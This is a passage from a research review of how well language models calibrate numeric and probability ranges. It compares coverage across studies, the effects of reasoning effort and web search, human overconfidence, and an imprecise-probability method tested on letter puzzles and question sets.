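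Errors in the "true" values are a less convincing explanation. Both Renda and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues calculated the correct answers from samples, so the answers are themselves slightly off. Hobor and colleagues required at least 500 responses per group in some cases, and with 500 responses a measured figure of 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If a model's belief about the real figure were perfectly calibrated, with a standard deviation of 5 points, its 95% ranges would still contain the measured figure 93.5% of the time. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, coverage would fall to 66%. Sampling error therefore matters only when a model's estimate is more precise than the survey's, and models with median errors of 20% to 90% are clearly not that precise.

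Unusable replies probably made coverage look better than it was, because the questions that still get usable answers tend to be easier. GPT-5-mini gave no usable range for a third of Hobor and colleagues' questions at its lowest reasoning setting, and Haiku gave none for a quarter at every setting. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-Reasoner at its lowest setting used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing for 88.8% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%, compared with about 25% at the higher settings, where it answered most or all of the questions. Unusable replies therefore don't help explain why coverage was so low.

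A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents that analyze data to estimate the effect of a treatment and give a 95% range around the estimate. Across 12 models, 72% of the ranges that missed were centered well enough but too narrow. These agents had data to work from, which helps them center their ranges in roughly the right place.

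Without data, the centers of models' ranges can be consistently far too high or too low. On questions about American health, the models in Hobor and colleagues' study gave a median estimate of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Renda and colleagues used the same health survey and found that their models tended to guess too high. The results don't conflict, because the two studies asked about different statistics. But they suggest that no single correction to the center would work everywhere, while wider ranges would help in both cases.

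### More reasoning and more information

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and the user can choose how much effort they use. Qin and Andriushchenko tested several effort settings with background text in the prompt and no search. The figures are the percentage of 90% intervals that contained the true value.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
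| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Opus 4.5 improved by 7 points, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference if we treat the two runs as independent. The changes for the other three models are small enough to be noise. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that more effort generally helps, but the evidence comes mostly from Opus 4.5.

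Hobor and colleagues found no such benefit. When they pooled the nine models that could reason at different settings, coverage did not change significantly with effort (p = 0.25), even though the ranges became wider relative to the estimates. This may be partly because Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner answered more of the hard questions at high effort, which would have lowered their coverage.

That can't be the reason for Opus 4.5, which is in both studies. It failed to answer fewer than 2% of Hobor and colleagues' questions at every setting, and its median error barely changed, from 23.6% at low effort to 22.9% at high effort. The more likely reason is that reasoning needs information to reason from. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompts included background text from which a model could work out a trend or notice a complication. Answering a question about a survey subgroup depends mainly on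 what the model remembers, and thinking for longer adds no new facts.

Other tests also found little effect. Renda and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o4-mini, the temperature of GPT-4o, and the system prompt (standing instructions given before a question) for both, and none of these changes had an important effect. Vivalt compared the highest effort settings with slightly lower ones, but measured forecast error rather than coverage. Lower effort raised the average squared error by up to 9% in some comparisons and reduced it by up to 3.5% in others.

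Giving models more information has changed coverage more than extra reasoning has, though not always for the better. On the news questions, background text generally improved coverage, and a search tool improved it further, especially for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.1 had 76% to 78% coverage with background text and 74.6% with search, so search may not have helped it.

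Hobor and colleagues let four models search the web on up to 100 of their questions, and the estimates got worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, improved, and its improvement could have been due to chance. These figures measure the error of the estimates, so they don't show how search affected coverage. Search could plausibly help with news and hurt here because the web has few figures for the exact groups in these questions but many for similar groups. A model that finds an official-looking number for a slightly different population may use it instead of its own better estimate.

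### Comparisons with people

People also give ranges that are too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) examined more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns by company executives and found that their 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) chose 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. For each, they gave GPT-4o the preceding ten years of monthly returns and asked for an expected return and an 80% range. These ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time.

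The model's large apparent advantage is hard to interpret because the tasks were different. The executives were forecasting the whole market, not individual stocks. Their forecasts also came from a single ten-year period, and everyone in the same survey round was forecasting the same return, so one crash could make most of that round's ranges wrong. The 13,300 forecasts therefore amount to far fewer than 13,300 independent tests.

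The table of past returns that GPT-4o was given is a better benchmark for its ranges. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of those returns as the range gave 78% coverage, 9 points better than the model. GPT-4o was too optimistic on average, yet it underestimated how often stocks have very good months, since 19% of returns were above its upper bound and 11% were below its lower one. The 2024 version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* reported a milder problem for GPT-4, with 12.7% above and 10.4% below, or about 77% coverage, and concluded that the model was considerably better calibrated than people. The later version keeps the comparison with executives but puts more emphasis on the model's own errors.

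Models' coverage is hard to compare with experts' because experts are usually consulted when nobody can check the answer. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used panels of language models to imitate the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read an anonymous summary of the panel's reasoning, and revise their estimates. They repeated three studies that had used human experts, on AI-assisted cyberattacks and on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The model panels agreed with the human panels on most quantities, but neither group's coverage can be measured because the true values are unknown.

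Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to estimate the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, where the answers could be checked. The average estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were within about 4 to 6 percentage points of the true rates, but the models' "plausibility ranges" contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases across the three sets. The prompt gave no confidence level, so this isn't strictly overprecision. Still, anyone who read "plausible" as "very likely" would often have been misled by the ranges.

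In a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026, a team of bots (programs built on language models) and a team of professional forecasters answered the same questions, including 21 about numbers. Participants gave a full probability distribution for each of these, and scored higher for placing more probability near the actual outcome. The bot team beat the professionals by an average of 3.47 points on these questions, after trailing by 23.2 in the spring 2025 tournament. Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples, but the change is consistent with Vivalt's test, in which newer models had better coverage.

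A team of bots could be well calibrated even if every member's ranges were too narrow, provided that the members were wrong in different directions. Metaculus combined a team's numeric forecasts by averaging their distributions, which makes the result wider whenever the members disagree. For example, if one bot's 90% range is 90 to 110 and another's is 110 to 130, both from normal distributions, the 90% range of the average runs from about 92 to 128, which is almost twice as wide as either original.

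## Do models widen their ranges when asked for more confidence or when they know less?

A good forecaster widens a range when the user asks for more confidence or when the question is harder. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a 95% range should be 1.5 times as wide as an 80% range and 2.3 times as wide as a 60% range. No fixed ratio applies to harder questions, but ranges should widen as the forecaster's typical errors grow.

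A model can widen its ranges when asked for more confidence but not when it knows less, or the reverse. Suppose a model always gives its estimate plus or minus 20% at the 90% confidence level and plus or minus 31% at the 99% level. It responds correctly to the confidence level, but its ranges are proportionally no wider for the number of beetles in a forest than for the population of France. Another model might give far wider ranges for the beetles than for the population, yet give the same ranges whether it is asked for 60% or 99% confidence.

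### The stated level

Bahaj and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, asking each question five times at each level. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the right answer about equally often at every level.

| Stated level | Company finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 17.0% | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| 70% | 16.1% | 59.8% | 68.0% |
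| 80% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

The model would have seemed well calibrated on medicine and slightly underconfident on general knowledge if it had been tested only at the 60% level. At 95%, its ranges had practically the same coverage, so they look badly overprecise. Coverage that matches the stated confidence at a single level can therefore be a coincidence.

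Coverage rises only on the finance questions, by about 4 points. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering raised its coverage on general knowledge to about 80%, but coverage was still slightly higher at the 60% level than at the 95% level. GPT-3.5-turbo was just as unresponsive to the requested confidence level.

Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between width and the stated level (between −0.009 and 0.012 in these tests). The correlation could hardly have been large whatever the models did, because it pools raw widths from questions whose answers differ enormously in size. One general-knowledge answer is nearly 10 trillion, about half the sum of all 1,606 answers in that set. Even if a model's widths were proportional to the answers and it widened every range by exactly the right factor at each level, a few gigantic ranges would account for nearly all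 the variation in width, and the correlation would be at most 0.014. The measured correlation varied by about 0.01 from run to run, so this test can't distinguish perfect widening from none.

Relative width would be a better measure. Bahaj and colleagues calculate it but average it over the five confidence levels, which hides any effect of the level. The evidence that the two models don't widen their ranges when asked for more confidence is therefore their flat coverage. Flat coverage doesn't quite prove that the widths stayed the same, because a wider range can still miss if it is far from the answer. This may well have happened on the finance questions, since the prompt seems to have left out the company reports they refer to. It is a less likely explanation for medicine and general knowledge, where most ranges contained the answer and many of the others presumably came close.

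Epstein and colleagues also found that coverage barely changed at higher confidence levels. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 of 1,000 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school science competition. Its ranges contained the right order of magnitude 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences could easily be chance. Rounding to whole-number exponents might make a well-calibrated model give the same range at 90% and 99%, but that range would then contain the answer at least 99% of the time.

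Some widening may also not show up in coverage, because a range that comes closer to the answer without reaching it still counts as a miss. The Winkler penalty for missing by a given distance is ten times as high at 99% as at 90%, so the average score of a model that gave identical ranges at both levels would rise at most tenfold. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by a factor of 8.5, which suggests that its 99% ranges came slightly closer to the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose by a factor of 10.4 and a small Grok model's by a factor of 11, so on average their 99% ranges probably missed by more than their 90% ranges did. A few very bad misses could account for this, but neither model's scores show any sign of the widening that the prompt called for.

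All of these models are small or old. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges on their news questions, with background text in the prompt. All three models gave wider ranges at higher confidence levels, but coverage was still too low at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

If the models' ranges were too narrow by a constant factor, the shortfall would normally shrink as the requested confidence rose. For example, if a model's ranges were always 71% as wide as they should be and its errors were normally distributed, coverage would be about 64% at the 80% level, 76% at 90% and 84% at 95%, so the shortfall would fall from 16 points to 11. A growing shortfall means that either the models widened their ranges by less than the normal ratios or their errors include more extreme misses than a normal distribution would produce.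 Mistakes about units would produce such misses, since no sensible amount of widening covers them.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that the logarithmic Winkler scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 improved at higher levels, while Gemini 3 Pro's got worse. The improvements are hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, the penalty for each unit of error rises from 10 at the 80% level to 40 at 95%. For the score to improve, the average distance by which ranges missed would have to fall by more than three quarters. That would take a surprising amount of widening for ranges that still fell short of their target coverage. If Qin and Andriushchenko instead kept the penalty the same at every level, the improvement would show only that wider ranges were better, which the low coverage already implied.

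Leaving the confidence level out of the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's coverage by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by nearly as much, from 73.6% to 67.0%. If errors are normally distributed, these drops mean that asking for 90% made the ranges only about 15% wider than the models' default ranges. GPT-5.4's default ranges would have needed to be about 65% wider to reach 90% coverage. So stating the level affects these models' ranges, but much less than it should. The comparison can't show how much of the effect is due to the number 90, because any stated level might suggest that someone will check the range, and so prompt a more careful answer.

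Several newer models had good coverage in Vivalt's test, but the test used only the 80% level. A model whose ranges always contain the true value about 80% of the time would do well on it, even if the model couldn't produce a 95% range on request.

### Fixing the width and asking for the confidence

Researchers can also test the link between width and confidence in reverse, by fixing the width and asking for the confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and a minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models then stated how likely their guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so one person's unusually long life can't distort the results.

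When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the actual probability did. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

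The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability for the five reasoning models, but only 0.48 for the other six. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A model scores 0 if its confidence falls exactly as fast as its chance of being right, and about 1 if its confidence never changes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so Haiku was about as confident of being within 1 year as within 20.

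Bahaj and colleagues leave open whether models fail to understand confidence levels or understand them but can't apply them. The lifespan results make a lack of understanding look unlikely, at least for reasoning models. But the lifespan task is unusually easy in one respect, because the prompt gives the width and the model only has to attach a probability to it. The models may also have learned the life tables in training. Asking the same models for 80%, 90% and 99% ranges on the same lifespans would show how much the form of the request affects calibration.

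### The difficulty of the question

The clearest case of a model ignoring difficulty is in Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*. They described 2,096 pairs of variables from real data sets to GPT-4o and asked it to predict each pair's correlation as a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the widths are comparable across pairs. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of exactly 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. Across all pairs, the 95% ranges implied by its answers contained the actual correlation only 49% of the time.

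Gong and Castro Fernandez traced the 0.1 to a misunderstanding. The sampling error of a correlation in a sample of 100 observations is roughly 1/√100, or 0.1, and GPT-4o seems to have defaulted to that sample size. It reported how much a correlation varies from sample to sample and left out its own uncertainty about the correlation's value. Hobor and colleagues' request for "a 95% confidence interval" may have caused the same confusion.

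GPT-4o's replies here are almost the reverse of GPT-4o-mini's in the tests by Bahaj and colleagues. When a range is calculated from a standard deviation, the formula ensures that it widens by the right amount as the requested confidence level rises, but here the width barely changes from one question to another.

GPT-4o-mini did appear to give wider ranges on harder questions. Bahaj and colleagues measured relative width by dividing the width of a range by its larger bound. By this measure, the model's ranges averaged about 0.6 on finance questions, between 0.4 and 0.5 on medicine, and about 0.3 on general knowledge. For positive bounds, 0.6 means the upper bound is 2.5 times the lower one, and 0.3 means it is about 1.4 times. Coverage was lowest on finance and highest on general knowledge, so the ranges were widest where the model knew least. Bahaj and colleagues conclude that models have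 some awareness of how hard a task is, even though they can't adjust their confidence when told to.

That is plausible, but a comparison of three question sets is weak evidence because the sets differ in more than difficulty. For example, many financial figures can be negative, and a range that crosses zero has a very large relative width. A range from −5 to 10 scores 1.5, while a range of the same width from 100 to 115 scores 0.13. The finance ranges could be wider on this measure partly because the model was uncertain whether a company's figure had gone up or down.

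Comparing questions within one subject avoids some of these problems. Renda and colleagues checked whether each model gave larger standard deviations for the statistics where its errors were larger. The models did so for health, but not reliably for company funding or salaries, and the results depended more on the subject than on the model. The health result may partly reflect differences in units, because the health questions cover 14 different measurements, while the salary questions all concern one. An error of 10 is small for cholesterol, which is often near 200, and impossible for a proportion between 0 and 1. If the comparison used raw numbers, standard deviations and errors would rise together across the measurements even if the model could not distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

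Qin and Andriushchenko found that all 11 of their models gave wider ranges where their errors were larger. They took the midpoint of each range as the model's estimate and divided both the width and the error by the true value. Dividing both by the same number could produce this trend by itself, even if a model gave the same range, "50 to 150", for four different questions.

| True value | Width divided by true value | Error divided by true value |
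|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The relative widths and errors are strongly related even though the range never changed, because a small true value makes both of them large.

Using the midpoint also makes wide, lopsided ranges look inaccurate even when the model's best guess is good. Suppose the true value is 30 and a model gives a median of 30 with a range from 1 to 1,000. The median is exactly right, but the midpoint is about 500, so the relative error comes out at nearly 16. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt asks for a median, so the same replies could be used for a better test. It would compare ln(u/l), the logarithm of the ratio of the bounds, with the distance between the logarithms of the median and the true value. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the trend is real.

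Comparing coverage on easy and hard questions is a safer guide. If a model widened its ranges in proportion to its errors, coverage would be about the same on both. But coverage was much lower on the news questions that took more searching, and GPT-4o-mini's was far lower on finance than on general knowledge. Models may well give wider ranges on harder questions, but not nearly wide enough.

### The same faults in people

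People's ranges have very similar faults. In an experiment by the decision theorists Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, first reported in 1969, students gave 98% ranges that missed the right answer 42% of the time. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overprecision from two other kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance and overrating it relative to other people's. In the studies they review, 90% ranges contained the correct answer less than half the time.

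These ranges are too narrow even for what the person knows. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for ranges for numbers such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, and found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been given the accuracy of people's information. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% range shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the truth 49% of the time, which agrees well with the other studies. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's ranges on the news questions were about 70% as wide as they should have been. This isn't a fair comparison, because GPT-5.4 answered different questions and could search for the answers.

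Soll and Klayman also found that people set widths inconsistently, which lowers coverage even when the average width is right. Suppose half of someone's 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are one and a half times as wide. The average width is right, but coverage is only 79%, because the narrow ranges lose more hits than the wide ones gain. The same applies to a language model whose widths vary at random, so low coverage doesn't always mean that ranges are too narrow on average.

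People also respond poorly to the stated confidence level. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are Only 50% Certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people asked for 90% ranges gave ranges about as wide as people asked for much less confidence did. When asked afterwards how sure they were that such ranges contained the answer, they often said about 50%. So people can partly recognize that their ranges are too narrow.

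People do give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at a California university about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and a novice in the other. Experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. Bahaj and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-4o-mini, whose ranges were narrower where it knew more but barely changed with the requested confidence level.

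The form of the question matters for people as well. According to *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappears when people judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer, instead of producing the range themselves. A similar effect might explain why reasoning models did well on the lifespan questions, where the width was fixed in advance.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman) proposes that people recall a few similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all such cases. If someone remembers four comparable cities and gives the smallest and largest of their populations as a range, that range will contain a fifth city's population only 60% of the time. This would also explain why people ignore the stated confidence level, since someone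 who has already used the most extreme cases they remember has no basis for a wider range when asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues similarly suggest that language models' coverage is flat because a model draws on only part of its distribution each time it answers.

Another explanation is that people are used to giving useful answers. A builder who says a job will take "between a week and a year" is very likely to be right, but the customer learns little. People may therefore give a range about as wide as they would give in conversation and pay little attention to the percentage. A language model could pick up the same habit from human text without recalling cases or weighing usefulness. So similar results in people and models don't show that the same process produces them. The similarity may also be fading, since newer models' 80% ranges in Vivalt's test had close to 80% coverage, which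 people rarely achieve.

Flat coverage is weak evidence that a model has no real uncertainty behind its ranges, because people fail the same test and they plainly have beliefs about how large cities are and when things happened. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, because a model could learn to multiply a standard width by 1.5 whenever a prompt says 95% instead of 80%. Wider ranges on the questions a model is likely to get wrong are better evidence of real uncertainty, since the model can produce them only if something in its processing distinguishes those questions from the rest.

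## What happens when a model is asked for a range of probabilities?

Researchers can't use coverage to test a range of probabilities, but they can check whether such ranges are wider where a model has less information and whether their width helps predict mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested both in a study released in March 2026 and published that August in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

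### How the method works

Their prompt asks the model for the lowest plausible probability of each possible answer and the highest one it could defend. If the question is open rather than multiple-choice, a separate prompt first asks the model to list every answer that could be correct under a reasonable reading of the question.

The answers share a total probability of 1. This holds even for the cricket question, where England and Wales are both arguably correct, because the probabilities describe which single answer someone would give. Software therefore checks that the lower probabilities sum to at most 1, and repeats the request if they don't. Lower probabilities of 0.6 for England and 0.5 for Wales would fail, because if England has at least 0.6, Wales can have at most 0.4.

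The score for a single answer is the width of its range, the upper probability minus the lower. If the model gives England a range of 0.3 to 0.6, the score is 0.3.

A score for the whole question is harder to define. Yang and colleagues start from the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers, such as "England or Wales". Twenty answers form more than a million groups, and the ranges for single answers don't fully determine the ranges for groups. They therefore use a simpler figure that the largest gap can never exceed:

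1 − (the sum of the lower probabilities).

If England and Wales each have a range of 0.3 to 0.6, the score is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4. The lower bounds assign 0.3 of the probability to each, which leaves 0.4 unassigned.

The limit follows from two facts. A group's upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of all the other answers taken together, and its lower probability is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities. The gap between the two is therefore 1 minus the group's lower probability minus the lower probability of everything else. This gap is at most 1 minus the sum of all the answers' lower probabilities.

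The actual gap can be much smaller, though. Suppose England and Wales are the only possible answers. If the probability of Wales is at most 0.6, England's must be at least 0.4, whatever lower bound the model gave. The table shows how the gap depends on the upper probability when the lower probability is fixed at 0.3.

| Range given to each country | Values that are actually possible | Largest gap | Score |
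|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.4 in every row because it ignores the upper probabilities. In the top row, only one distribution fits the model's reply, so there is no imprecision. A good score therefore can't show that the upper probabilities carry any information.

Yang and colleagues tried three other ways of asking. In the first, the model gives betting prices that sum to 1, which provide a single probability for each answer and measure how ambiguous the question is. The second collects single probabilities from several runs or several models, then takes the lowest and highest for each answer. In the third, the model rates how possible each answer is from 0 to 1, and the ratings can have any sum. The researchers divide these ratings by the largest and use the second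 largest result as the score for ignorance, so ratings of 1 for England and 0.8 for Wales give 0.8. The drawback for the cricket question is that a model with the information that both countries were hosts could reasonably rate both answers as fully possible, and would then get the highest score for ignorance.

### Ambiguity and ignorance in a letter puzzle

A range should widen when the model lacks information, but not just because a question has several good answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule from examples. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then shifted the letters one position around the word, so LAMP might become CYNZ. In the examples, each letter of the result also had some chance of being lower case, as in CyNZ. The grading ignored case, so the random capitalization created many acceptable answers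 without making it harder to give a correct one.

They ran each setting 25 times, with five random seeds for each of five sets of examples. With 80 examples in the prompt, they raised the noise from 0 to 0.5. The scores based on ranges stayed almost flat, while the uncertainty implied by an ordinary confidence score rose roughly in proportion to the noise. They then fixed the noise at 0.25 and increased the number of examples from 0 to 80. The model made fewer errors, and its ranges narrowed closely in line with that drop, but its ordinary confidence score did not reflect the improvement.

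These results are consistent with width measuring ignorance. A model that always gave the same width would pass the noise test but fail the other, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone.

The ordinary confidence score's poor result may be misleading, however. At a noise level of 0.25, the chance that a four-letter answer appears entirely in capitals is 0.75⁴, or 32%. At 0.5, it is 6%. If the model counted only an exact match, including case, as "correct", its confidence should fall as the noise rises. The experiment shows that ranges and single probabilities respond to different things, but it doesn't show that the single probabilities were wrong.

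The ranges might also have depended on the number of examples rather than on what the model learned from them. A model could give narrower ranges after 80 examples than after 5 just because there were more of them, whether or not it had found the rule. This could be tested by adding 75 examples that contain no new information, such as repeats of the first 5. If the ranges still narrowed, their width would be a poor guide to what the model had learned.

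*XU-RS* (2026) sets such requirements for models trained to produce widths directly. These models can assign probability to a set of answers as well as to a single one. If a model puts 0.4 on "England or Wales", this adds 0.4 to each country's upper probability and nothing to either's lower probability. Before explaining a model's widths, *XU-RS* requires that the chosen answer's range narrow in at least 90% of paired prompts when a result that distinguishes between the answers is added. It also requires that changing an irrelevant detail alter widths by no more than 0.02 on average. The same paired prompts would be a good test for ordinary models that are simply asked for ranges.

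### Predicting which answers are wrong

On real questions, Yang and colleagues tested whether the width of the range for the model's chosen answer could identify mistakes. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has an AUROC of 1.

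The experiments used 200 questions from each of three sets, and each test was repeated five times. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice exam questions. MAQA and AmbigQA consist of open questions, and the experiments included only those with a single correct answer. The table compares the width of a range with an ordinary confidence score.

| Questions | GPT-5, single score | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
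|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

Asking for ranges made almost no difference for GPT-5, with slightly worse results on AmbigQA. For Gemini, it improved the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three question sets. Any one of those gains could be luck. If Gemini got 40 of 200 questions wrong, an AUROC near 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.045 from the choice of questions alone. But the improvement is probably real, because comparing two scores on the same questions is more precise than that standard error suggests, and three similar gains are unlikely to be chance.

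The improvement from asking for a range may not come from the range itself. The study also asked models for their four best answers with a probability for each, and used only the top answer's probability. On MMLU-Pro, this raised Gemini's AUROC to 0.765, more than half the gain from ranges, and GPT-5's to 0.873, higher than with ranges. On AmbigQA, it hardly helped Gemini (0.670). Considering several answers may explain part of the gain on multiple-choice questions, but it can't explain all of it.

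Ties could be another cause. Models tend to reuse a few confidence scores, and AUROC gives only half credit for two answers with the same score. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that three values made up 91.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on a test of general knowledge, and three made up 83.2% of GPT-5.2's. Gemini's most common score was 100 out of 100. Two bounds allow many more combinations than one number, so width may separate answers that would otherwise be tied. This would help most for a model that reuses a few scores most often, which fits the larger gain for Gemini, although the two studies used different versions of each model.

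### Does width add anything to a single probability?

A probability range centered near 0 or 1 has to be narrow. Suppose a model answers three questions and gives its answers ranges of 0.95 to 0.99, 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.4 to 0.7. The widths are 0.04, 0.2 and 0.3, and the midpoints are 0.97, 0.8 and 0.55, so ordering the answers from narrowest to widest range is the same as ordering them from highest to lowest midpoint. Width can therefore predict errors well even when it adds no information to a good single probability.

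Comparing the AUROC of the width with those of the lower bound, the upper bound and the midpoint from the same replies would largely settle this. For example, if a model's upper bounds for its chosen answers were always close to 1, the width would be roughly 1 minus the lower bound, and the upper bound would again contribute nothing.

Predicting errors is also an odd test of whether width means what it is supposed to. In the coin example, the unfamiliar coin should get a much wider range than the familiar one. But if someone picks unfamiliar coins without favoring either side, a guess of "heads" will be wrong half the time with both kinds. Among questions with the same balance of evidence, a wider range doesn't have to mean more errors. A high AUROC may therefore be a better sign that widths resemble ordinary confidence than that they measure the weight of evidence.

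Yang and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to the intended meaning. For some questions, other researchers had estimated a reference distribution of answers from how often each answer appears with the question in a large collection of text. Yang and colleagues measured how far the model's own distribution was from this reference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. They then checked whether questions with a larger divergence had higher uncertainty scores. The range-based scores agreed with the divergence consistently well, and better than ordinary confidence scores did.

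This is decent evidence that the ranges reflect gaps in knowledge, with two reservations. How often an answer appears in text is only a rough guide to how probable it should be. The comparison also used the score for whole questions, which ignores the upper probabilities, so it supports the view that models give informative lower probabilities but doesn't test the upper ones.

None of these tests measures calibration. If a model halved the width of every range, the AUROC would stay the same, because the order of the questions wouldn't change. So the results can't show whether 0.3 to 0.6 was a better reply than 0.4 to 0.5. It's also unclear what would refute such a range. A range of 0 to 1 always meets the definition of calibration for probability ranges in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

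The wording of the request matters here too, because it defines what the bounds mean. "Plausible" and "defensible" have no agreed threshold. A model might treat a probability as defensible if one expert in five would accept it, or only if most would. Asking for two numbers also suggests they should differ, so a model with a precise belief might give two different numbers just to comply. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang asked models for five estimates of one probability and tried to avoid this problem by letting them give the same estimate five times. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume models interpret their prompts correctly and report uncertainty roughly rationally, and that nobody can fully verify the second assumption.

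### Questions that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar

A question can have several good answers and also be one the model knows little about. Yang and colleagues multiplied the ambiguity score from betting prices by the score from ranges, rather than adding them, because the two have different scales. On AmbigQA with the ambiguous questions included, the product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the methods they compared it with.

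However, the product of the two scores is close to zero whenever either score is, so a clear question about an obscure fact could look safe just because it isn't ambiguous. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer would probably do better to look at both scores, because a high ambiguity score is a reason to ask the user what they meant, while a wide range is a reason to look the answer up.

### Which answer does the model choose?

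If ranges reflect something that guides a model's behavior, they should be related to the answers it picks. Decision theorists have proposed different rules for choosing under imprecise probabilities. A cautious rule, maximin, is to pick the answer whose range has the highest lower bound, and an optimistic one, maximax, is to pick the answer whose range has the highest upper bound. If one answer has a range of 0.4 to 0.5 and another has 0.3 to 0.8, maximin favors the first and maximax favors the second.

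On AmbigQA, maximin matched the models' actual choices best, ahead of both maximax and choosing the answer with the highest single probability. This result is more interesting than the small improvements in AUROC because it connects the ranges to the models' choices.

The success of the cautious rule, maximin, doesn't show that the model compared lower probabilities before choosing. Rounding could easily leave several answers tied for the highest upper probability, in which case maximax doesn't pick out a single answer. The single probabilities and the ranges came from different requests, and one request may have produced numbers that fit the choices better. A model that has already settled on "England" might also give England a high lower probability to be consistent. Maximin uses only the lower bounds, so the upper bounds didn't contribute to its success in this test, just as they didn't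 contribute in the score for whole questions.

### Ranges for the risk of human extinction

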